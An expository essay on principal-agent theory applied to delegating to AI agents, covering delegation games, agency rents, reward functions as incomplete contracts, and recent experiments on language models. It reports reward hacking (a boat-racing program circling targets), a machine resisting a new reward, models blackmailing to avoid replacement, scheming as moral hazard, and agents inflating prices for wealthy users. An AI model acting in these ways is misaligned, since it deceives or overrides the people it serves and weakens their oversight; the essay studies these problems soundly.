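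The principal often has to decide whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will arise. When each decision is whether to accept or refuse a gamble, Herrmann and colleagues suggest scoring a decision-maker by expected loss, which is the average amount lost by accepting bad gambles plus the average amount missed by refusing good ones. If the principal and agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no higher than hers. For example, an agent whose different values raise the expected loss by 2 per decision is still worth having if its better knowledge lowers it by 3.

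Reach changes the comparison because the agent may face different gambles. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff is not negative. One of the boxes available to the decision-maker comes up at random:

| Possible payoffs | Average | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
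| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Neither opens the third box, so Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 by herself and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90 if she delegates to Bob. Bob is worth hiring even though he is no better than Alice at judging a box.

Herrmann and colleagues note that she would still gain if Bob charged a fee smaller than the margin between his score and hers, which is 1.46. But that margin overstates his value to her. The paper's score for this case subtracts gains from losses, so a good payoff in an unopened box counts twice, once as a loss and once as a missed gain. The difference in actual payoffs is 1.23, which is the most she should pay him per box.

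A principal can gain by delegating even to an agent that tries to harm her, if the agent's worst available option is better for her than her own best option. But an agent's greater abilities can also increase her losses. If the overconfident agent from the first example can launch ten projects in the time she would take to consider one, she loses 25 instead of 2.5.

Principals can partly learn from experience whom to trust. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose whether to act or delegate, and her choices moved towards the better option. They warn that learning this way becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A principal could tolerate ten bad restaurant bookings while learning that an agent is overconfident, but not ten bad company takeovers.

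### Honest incompetence

In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) extended agency theory to agents who are honest and dutiful but can be incompetent. He found that, with one exception, these assumptions lead to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory of self-interested agents. Evidence that firms supervise their staff or limit their powers therefore does not prove that the staff are selfish.

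Suppose a shop loses 50 a week, either because its manager takes money from the till or because he miscounts the stock. In either case, checks costing 20 a week would recover 40 of the loss. The owner gains by paying for them, and the agency cost is then 30, made up of the 20 spent on checks and the 10 still lost. Someone who saw only the shop's accounts could not tell whether the manager was stealing or miscounting.

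The remedies for theft and error do differ. A manager who bought the shop from its owner would stop stealing from it but would still miscount. Similarly, giving a machine its principal's utility function removes its reason to take what belongs to the principal but does not correct its errors.

### Measuring alignment and ability separately

If faithful and unfaithful agents can produce the same losses, it would be useful to measure alignment and ability separately. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) do this for delegation games, in which several principals each hand all decisions to their own agent and the agents then interact.

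In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion takes 3 from each on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The payoffs to the first and second car are:

| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

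Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they could average 4 if they split up. The passengers' payoffs may differ from the cars', but we assume for now that they are the same.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Put the principal's and the agent's utilities on a common scale, then take one minus half the distance between them |
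| Individual capability | Divide what the agent gains over its worst option by the gap between its best and worst options, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | Take one minus the average distance between each agent's utilities and their joint welfare, giving more weight to stronger preferences |
| Collective capability | Measure how far the agents get from the worst stable outcome towards the best joint outcome |

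To put utilities on a common scale, one can subtract their average and divide by the square root of the sum of their squares. Alignment is then 1 if principal and agent share objectives and 0 if they rank all gambles in opposite order.

The traveller and her agent, who disagreed only about the value of an ordinary trip, have an individual alignment of about 0.89. A car that chose its road by tossing a coin would have an individual capability of 0.5, because its result would on average be halfway between its worst and best options. The two cars have a collective alignment of about 0.35, since each most wants the autobahn to itself. Their collective capability is 0 if they both take the autobahn and 1 if they take different roads.

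For agents that make mistakes, collective capability is measured from the worst outcome that mistakes of the same size could produce. Good cooperation can therefore make up for individual errors. Any combination of the four values is possible, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on another.

### Faithful agents and poor joint outcomes

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when agents are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their own principals, the principals can still end up far from their best joint outcome. The loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs.

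In an invented example, two farmers share a well, and each has an agent that controls a pump. If both agents hold back, each farmer gets 100. If only one agent pumps extra, its farmer gets 101 and the other gets −1. If both pump extra, the well runs low and each farmer gets 0. Pumping extra earns a farmer 1 more whatever the other agent does, so both faithful agents pump extra. Each farmer then gets 100 less than if both agents had held back, a large loss given that the best and worst payoffs are only 102 apart.

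This loss arises because the farmers' objectives conflict and each agent faithfully pursues its own farmer's objectives, not because the farmers delegated. They would have done the same if they had controlled the pumps themselves, and neither would gain from having a less faithful agent while the other's stayed the same. Each agent can be free of agency costs, by the standard of its own principal, while the two farmers together do badly.

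Nearly matching preferences do not guarantee the agents a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which collective alignment approaches 1 but the only stable outcome is close to the worst. In other games, perfectly capable agents would give everyone their ideal outcome, but even slight errors can leave them near the worst one. An agent acting alone loses little from a slight error in this sense, because no other agent reacts to it.

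The size of the units in which an agent measures utility makes no difference with one principal, but it can also cause problems with several. Suppose one parking space is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, but Ben's agent uses units half the size and so values the space at 16. If the two agents cooperate perfectly to maximise the sum of their utilities, Ben gets the space. No other arrangement would be better for both people, but their total is 8 instead of 10. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect alignment and capability ensure the best total for the principals if the ratio between an agent's units and its principal's is the same for every pair.

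### A bound on the principals' losses

The main theorem combines the measures into a limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible one. Stated in words, the shortfall is at most the sum of:

- four times the average, over all principals, of the size of the principal's utilities times her agent's misalignment (one minus individual alignment)
- the loss that the agents' individual errors could cause
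- the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best joint outcome, times one minus collective capability
- a remainder for differences in scale between the agents.

The factor of four holds for the measure of size used above, and the second and third terms need converting into the principals' units. The remainder can be zero if all the agents use matching scales or have identical preferences. Separately, the lower the collective alignment, the further the best joint outcome can be from the ideal in which every agent gets its favourite result.

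For two faithful, capable cars that both take the autobahn, the first, second and fourth terms are zero and the third is 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose on average. The first term can be much looser. If each car's alignment with its passenger fell to 0.9, the bound would rise by about 1.73, a large increase when the average payoff can only range from 0 to 4. The bound therefore allows a large loss even when the measured misalignment is small, but it doesn't show that one will occur.

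Sourbut and colleagues checked the results on randomly generated games. In one set of games with about ten outcomes each, they varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and used 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Games with up to 1,000 outcomes showed the same general pattern, but with looser bounds.

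They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment just by comparing what principals and agents gain from the outcomes that occur, but to estimate capability she also has to know what the agents could have achieved, which she may never see. She has to watch the agents both separately and together, because agents that do well alone may cooperate badly. In these small mathematical games, the observer could see everyone's payoffs. With a real machine, she would also have to infer its utilities, which could easily make alignment harder to estimate than capability.

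### Agents abler than their principals

So far, a better-informed or more capable agent has mostly been good for its principal. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson about whether this remains true when the agent is far more capable than its principal.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which machines pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, instead of what people really want. Some of these machines also seek influence for themselves, and people gradually lose control. Hanson treats this as a prediction about agency rents. An agent earns a rent when it gets more than the minimum needed to secure its services, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. Principals can also lose value that no agent gains, which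 Hanson calls agency failure.

Hanson expects agency rents and failures to grow roughly in line with what machines do for people. If machines do twice as much, people lose about twice as much to rents and failures but still get twice the benefit. For Christiano's fear to come true, losses would have to grow so much faster than the activity that people end up worse off than before. Hanson knows of no support for this in the very large economic literature on agency. Economists have found that agency relations get harder when more is hidden, when results are noisier, when the parties are more impatient or averse to risk, and when agents are harder to replace or coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as smart as agents can be, and the rents are still modest.

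He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid agents. He argues that anyone who thinks machines will be radically different should have to show why.

A principal can usually refuse to hire an agent. If she understands what the agent might do, she will hire it only when she expects to gain, however clever it is. A cleverer agent may get a larger share of the benefit, but under this condition it cannot leave her worse off on average than if she had hired nobody.

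Carlier and Davidson reply that most of the models assume a principal who is as rational as her agent and knows every action it could take. The large literature contains many perfectly rational agents, but their principals are nearly always perfectly rational too. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have therefore seldom modelled cases like the child monarch.

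This matters most when the agent can do something the principal has not thought of. Suppose a job is worth 10 to her after she pays the agent. She knows the agent might be lazy, which would cost her 3, so she expects at least 7 and hires it. She does not know that it can also gain a little for itself by doing something that costs her 1,000. Her right to refuse does not protect her, because she saw no reason to use it. A model that leaves out this action will predict modest losses only because of that omission.

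Carlier and Davidson also argue that the models are brittle, because each describes a particular relationship in a highly structured setting, and a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. There is no general result on the size of agency rents, so we could not learn what to expect from a new kind of agent by averaging over existing models. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which may not hold if agents become more powerful than the courts.

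Finally, they deny that Christiano's scenario needs unusually large rents. Machines could earn ordinary rents, save them and eventually use them to gain influence. Economists can use agency theory to estimate how much an agent earns, but not to predict what it will later do with the money. Competition between agents may eliminate even ordinary rents. This could happen more easily with machines than with people, because a company can copy a machine but not an experienced employee.

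Hanson answered that this complaint applies to any theory, since every theory rests on assumptions someone can question. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had strong reason to model this if it caused a large share of actual agency problems. The economists Carlier and Davidson consulted said such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson replied that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow almost directly from its assumptions, and that model is still useful.

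Political scientists have found one way in which ability does make agents harder to manage. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a trade-off between competence and control. A competent agent has leverage because the principal depends on its contribution, and restricting the agent makes it less competent. This trade-off does not support Christiano's more drastic fear, because a principal with a powerful and useful agent may still be much better off than one with no agent.

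The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hanson makes a good case that greater ability alone does not make an agent harmful, and that losses need not outgrow benefits when the principal understands her situation. Carlier and Davidson are more convincing about how far the existing models apply. They do not show, or claim to show, that the losses from very able machines would be large. They think that new models of rents could be informative, but that models of unforeseen catastrophes would mostly reflect the modellers' assumptions.

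Shared objectives would remove much of what worries both sides. An agent that values only what its principal values has no reason to collect rents at her expense, and she need not fear its leverage. The young monarch would then do well to choose the ablest regent available, as long as his judgement is sound. But a regent with a talent for raising armies may still judge a war badly. If he wrongly gives it an 80 percent chance of success, that talent makes him more dangerous, even though he shares the child's objectives.

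## Whether a machine's objectives can match its principal's

In the regent example, the regent shares the child's objectives by assumption. A real machine gets its objectives from people, who write them down or choose the data and rewards used to train it. If they leave something out, the machine's objectives differ from theirs, even though nobody wanted a conflict.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

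Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with a familiar problem in law and economics. An employer could in theory align a worker's interests perfectly with her own through a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. A reward function plays the same part in reinforcement learning, since it gives the machine a value for every combination of state and action. In practice people can rarely write either one in full, for similar reasons:

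| Why contracts have gaps | The parallel for reward functions |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting take time and money | So does engineering |
| A court cannot verify some facts | No known method can train a machine on some rewards |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Designers expect to revise the reward |
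| The parties rely on a third party, such as a court, to settle disputes | Designers could also leave gaps for a third party to fill |
| One party hides what it knows to get better terms | An advanced machine might hide what it knows to keep its current reward |

Some of these gaps are sensible choices. A designer who expects to learn more next month may do better to start with a rough reward than to wait. Other gaps are hard to notice. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

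Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a worker comes to a job with his own utility function, while a machine and its designer share a goal in principle. But the machine acts on the reward function it was given. If that function differs from what the designer wants, an action can raise the machine's reward and leave the designer worse off, or the reverse, as if the machine had interests of its own.

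### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the AI researcher Dario Amodei and his colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and someone later puts a vase in its path. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot earns 1 for each box and that the vase is worth 50 to its owner. In an hour, the robot can move 80 boxes by going around the vase or 100 by knocking it over.

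| Route | Robot's reward | Value to the owner if each box is worth 1 | Value to the owner if each box is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the vase | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Through the vase | 100 | 50 | 450 |

With ordinary boxes, the robot goes through the vase and the owner loses 30 compared with the better route. She could add a penalty of 50 for breaking the vase, but that wouldn't protect a laptop that may be on the floor tomorrow. The penalty can also be wrong for the vase itself. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies worth 5 each, the robot should go straight through, but with a reward of 1 per box and a penalty of 50 it goes around, and she loses 50. A penalty for every change to the room would not help either, because it would also penalize moving the boxes.

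The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people strongly for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Sometimes the remedy is to reward the measurable work less. Suppose the robot's designers have only a crude signal for care, which adds 15 to the reward when nothing falls over. At 1 per box, the 20 extra boxes are worth more than that bonus, but at 0.7 per box they are worth only 14, so the robot goes around the vase.

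Another option is to make the reward depend on more outcomes. In economics, a principal who cannot specify everything she wants from an agent can sometimes sell him the firm, so that he bears all the consequences of his decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this as equivalent to giving a robot the true human utility function. They ask, for instance, whether the reward for a program that tags photographs on a social network should also depend on advertising revenue and bad publicity. Such a reward would penalize some offensive mistakes, but not harm that doesn't affect the company's finances.

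### What fills the gaps between people

A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase. His contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom supply the missing term. If he broke it, the owner could charge him for it, he might lose his job and his reputation, and he would probably feel guilty. Both sides know this when they agree to the job, so they can leave most things unwritten, whereas the robot has only its reward function to guide it.

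Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms outside the reward function. They think a list of those norms would be as impossible to write as a complete contract, so the machine would have to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn in the circumstances, and count those actions as costs. For example, if the vase is sacred to the patients who need the medical supplies, breaking it could be wrong after all.

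Language models have probably made it easier since 2018 to predict what people will disapprove of, because they learn from a great deal of writing about what people find acceptable. But a model can predict disapproval correctly and still give it too little weight when choosing what to do.

Norms also differ from the principal's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning norms as a separate research programme, because norms come from the behaviour of a group. A machine that follows them may refuse to do something its principal wants, such as hide income from the tax office. Filling the gaps with norms can therefore make the machine better behaved while moving its objectives further from the principal's.

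### The specification gap and the information gap

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe delegation to a machine as a principal-agent problem "without divergent interests". They attribute the residual loss to gaps in specification and information, and to hidden action. The vase example shows a specification gap, since the objective given to the machine differs from its principal's. The hotel booking example shows an information gap, since the software shared the traveller's objective but had no information about which district suited her.

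Either gap can lead a robot to break a vase. The robot may fail to detect the vase even though its reward penalizes breaking it, or it may detect the vase but have a reward that doesn't penalize breaking it. A better camera would help in the first case but not in the second, which requires a better reward.

The phrase "without divergent interests" can therefore mislead. The robot has no stake in moving boxes, but if its reward omits the vase, it ranks the two routes in the opposite order from its owner, so by the definition used here they do not share objectives. Of the two gaps, only the information gap shows that agency costs can persist when objectives are the same.

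Darapaneni and colleagues also hold that losses compound when agents delegate to other agents. For example, if each of three handovers preserved 90 percent of what the principal wanted, about 73 percent would remain. They recommend limiting the authority that passes down the chain and placing human approval where it does the most good, rather than trying to align incentives. They leave open how far losses compound in real chains, and note that nobody has measured the harm from each unreviewed action.

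LaCroix's argument applies to both gaps. If principal-agent problems are fundamentally about information, then giving a machine the right objective means getting information from the principal to the machine. A few fixed signals may be enough for a narrow task, but they cannot express everything a person might want in an open-ended one. This is why he thinks robust alignment requires linguistic communication. Suppose a room contains ten objects, any combination of which might need protecting. A principal who used a separate signal for each possible instruction would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 signals. If she had a word for each object and could combine them, she would need only ten words.

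This is a good argument that language is useful, but language may not be necessary. The human who made one paperclip and one staple showed the robot almost everything it needed to know without using words. Language is also not sufficient, since contracts are written in language and still have gaps.

### Learning the objective on the job

One reply is that nobody needs to write the objective in full. The machine can start out uncertain about the objective and keep learning about it from people, as in an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that such an agent may value human input, and suggest that it could therefore be less likely to resist a correction to its reward.

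Suppose the box robot thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the vase is worth 50 boxes and a 70 percent chance that it is worthless. Going through the vase gains 20 boxes and loses an average of 15, so it is worth 5 more than going around. Asking the owner takes time worth 2 boxes, but then the robot goes through only if the vase is worthless. Asking is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 more than going around, so the robot asks.

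The robot asks only if it already believes there is at least about a 7 percent chance that the vase matters. Otherwise it goes through without asking. If its designers left the vase out of the things that might matter, that chance is zero, and by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. This cannot happen in an assistance game, because the robot knows the prior distribution from which the true reward is drawn. Real designers have to choose the possibilities themselves, so the specification gap can reappear in their choice. Including more possibilities helps, but the robot then needs more evidence to tell them apart.

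Learning also depends on how the machine interprets people. An owner who steps over a toy without picking it up may be indifferent to it or in a hurry. If the machine has a wrong model of human behaviour, more observations can make the machine more confident in the wrong objective.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the results on uncertain rewards as mainly theoretical. They also warn that a powerful machine could treat a change of reward as a renegotiation. If a contract turns out to require the wrong work, the contractor can demand payment for changing it, and the original terms determine how much. A machine optimizing its original reward might likewise prepare to resist a new one. Designers would need to plan for later changes when they wrote the first reward.

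### When effort is privately costly

Two agents can receive the same payoff from a result and still have different utility functions, because one of them has to do the work. Suppose two agents will cross a bridge, and checking it first is worth 10 to each of them. The effort of checking lowers the checker's utility by 6. An agent gets 4 if it checks the bridge and 10 if the other does, so each prefers the other to do it. They would share objectives only if each gave the other's effort the same weight as its own.

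If agents split a single payoff, the work may go undone. Suppose a check is worth 10 to a team of two equal agents and costs 6 to whichever agent does it. Each agent's share is only 5, so neither gains by doing the check, although the team would gain 4. Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 as moral hazard in teams. A machine does not get tired, but designers can create the same problem by charging each agent for the computing it uses while dividing the reward for the result.

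Malenfant (2026) built a text game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent must choose an option in its own case, and one option is unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by giving up a small task of its own and paying a fee. That agent can then post a warning.

In one experiment, a script controlled the other players so that a single model's decision settled the outcome. Doing its own task earned the model 0.35. Looking up the danger cost it a fee k and made the team succeed, which was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share α. Looking it up therefore paid the model only if

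α > 0.35 + k.

If the fee was 0.10, the model needed a share above 0.45. The team gained 1 − 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.55 from the lookup no matter how it divided the reward.

Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of them largely followed the formula. These are the rates at which they looked up the danger when doing so lost them 0.05, broke even or gained them 0.05:

| Model | Lost 0.05 | Broke even | Gained 0.05 |
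|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 looked up the danger in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent of such cases, although its rate was much lower near the break-even point. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly when tested, and in their written explanations they sometimes prioritized protecting the other agent. They acted more like agents that shared the team's objectives than like agents pursuing their assigned payoff.

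These results show that some models will act on a private cost if someone gives them one. They do not show that language models dislike effort, because the experimenter set the costs. Behaviour also varied with the setting. In the full game, where its partner had no script, Fable 5 looked up the danger in 56 percent of cases when this was free and never when the fee was 0.40.

Malenfant also found a specification gap. An automatic method for rewriting prompts raised the success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which the model looked up the danger fell from 51 percent to almost zero. In the game's standard cases, the option that looked most valuable was always unsafe, and the new prompts told the model to avoid that option. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The score rewarded correct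 answers without requiring the model to look up the danger. A different method, which gave credit for lookups only if they improved the result across cases that looked identical, kept success at 100 percent in all three versions of the game.

### The user, the deploying firm and the developer

An AI service usually involves at least three parties: the user who wants the work done, the firm that deploys an agent to do it, and the developer of the underlying language model. One company may both develop the model and deploy the agent. When the developer and the deploying firm are separate companies, their interests can differ even if the model has no interests of its own.

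Suppose a user pays a flat fee of 3 for an answer worth 10 if it is right. The firm can use a small model that costs it 0.5 and is right 60 percent of the time, or a large one that costs it 1.5 and is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| User's average gain | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Deploying firm's profit | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer's revenue | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The user and the developer prefer the large model, but the firm chooses the small one. If the firm instead charged by the token, the unit of text that language models process, it would have a reason to make the model give long answers to easy questions. That would suit the developer too, but not the user.

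Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a firm that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the firm a share α of its value. With x tokens, a model's accuracy is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. Extra tokens help less and less. If each token costs c, measured relative to what accuracy is worth to the customer, the firm uses no tokens unless its share is above τ = c/(Mk). Above that level, it stops when another token would cost more than its share of the improvement, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). The customer keeps 1 − α of the value, and her best offer is α = √τ.

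When M = 100 and τ = 0.04, the customer offers the firm 20 percent, and accuracy reaches 80. She keeps 64, while the firm receives 16 and spends 6.4 of it on tokens, for a profit of 9.6. Together they gain 73.6. Someone who received the whole value and paid for the tokens would raise accuracy to 96 and gain 83.1. The agency cost is about 9.6, or 11.5 percent of the achievable gain. It equals the firm's profit, a match that Sreenivas and Larson attribute to the particular shape of the accuracy curve.

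The share also affects which model the firm uses. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to small, openly available models. On a set of mathematics problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters levelled off at about 50 percent accuracy and one with 3 billion at about 82 percent. At the assumed token prices, the firm should switch to the larger model when its share exceeds about 37 percent. A simulated firm that learned by trial and error switched at about 41 percent. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the prices so that a switch would occur, and they assumed that the customer could check quality for free, so the figures illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate losses in real markets.

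In this model, the language model never makes a decision against the customer. Even if a developer built a language model that shared its users' objectives exactly, the firm deploying it could limit its tokens or replace it with a cheaper one.

### Recommendations that vary with the user's wealth

A personal agent that reads someone's email should be well placed to learn what she wants. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested what 13 language models did with such access in about 325,000 runs. The models recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science from fixed lists of 200 options. They acted for 32 invented users, who covered every combination of five two-level traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The requests did not mention income, so the researchers could attribute price differences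 to what the models learned about the user.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every type of decision for which they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the gap between wealthy and low-income users for five of the models. The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of prices, averaged across the types of decision. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

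| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | 0.03 |

These gaps do not prove that the agents served anyone badly. A wealthy traveller may well want a direct flight and a wider seat, and a good human assistant would take that into account. However, the increases for wealthy users were larger than the decreases for low-income users. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, recommended flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for low-income users. Recommended insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for low-income users.

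When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users, a gap of $208. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the user can comfortably afford. An exact price limit, which seems to have left less room for interpretation, nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

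Hiding financial information reduced the flight gaps for capable models to roughly $20 or less. Hiding other traits generally did not help. Withholding employment details from Opus 4.8 increased its insurance gap from $284 to $317 a month. Models could also infer wealth from ordinary emails, and the gap was sometimes larger when they could read fewer of them. Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. The researchers suspect that models open the financial emails first and that reading the rest of the inbox then weakens their effect.

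Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation" without assuming that the models have intentions. The models had nothing to gain from a more expensive ticket, so the behaviour looks more like a mistake about the objective than a salesman's pursuit of commission, though the user overpays either way.

The users and price lists were fictional, each test was a single exchange, and dividing people into rich and poor may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers did not measure whether users would have been happier with other options, and they did not test instructions telling the agent not to profile users. They left out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and decision because the models too often invented options or prices.

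### Treating machines as ordinary agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists already have the right tools for systems in which a supervisor, human or machine, delegates to language models. They say such systems have both classic features of a principal-agent problem, hidden information and conflicting goals. Information is hidden, they argue, because each agent works from its own instructions and documents, nobody can fully interpret its internal calculations, and its written reasoning may be incomplete. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite tests in which models from every developer sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

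They apply this to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the principal's. A model that secretly acts against its principal now is an example of moral hazard. One that appears aligned until it is trusted, and then acts against its principal, is an example of adverse selection. If these categories apply, remedies such as audits, screening and rewards may apply too. In one of their examples, an employer cannot see how hard a miner works. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

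One of three objections that Rauba and colleagues answer is that economic models assume rational agents, while even people often fall short of that standard. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification, and that it suits language models better than people because developers train them to optimise an objective. But training a model to score well does not guarantee that it will pursue any single objective afterwards, and in Malenfant's experiment Fable 5 regularly chose the lower payoff even though it interpreted the numbers correctly.

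Another objection is that better technology could let a supervisor see everything its agents do. Rauba and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably infer a model's intentions, even with complete access to its internal states. They add that a supervisor who could follow everything without effort would have little reason to delegate. The second argument is more persuasive, because a supervisor that reads every document its agents read saves little work. It might still delegate to agents with better skills, though.

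The last objection is that incentives designed for people may not work on machines. Rauba and colleagues reply that designers can restrict what an agent is able to do as well as reward it. Unlike restrictions, rewards require the machine to care about something, and it is not clear what the equivalent of the miner's $100 would be for a language model. A reward described in a prompt can influence behaviour, as it did for the models that followed their assigned payoffs in Malenfant's game, but this may not hold for a model pursuing a hidden goal.

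The economic approach is most useful where interests conflict, including those of the user and the firm that runs the model. Rauba and colleagues say that hidden information alone is not a problem, because agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully. But honesty does not guarantee that the right information reaches whoever decides, as the hotel booking showed.
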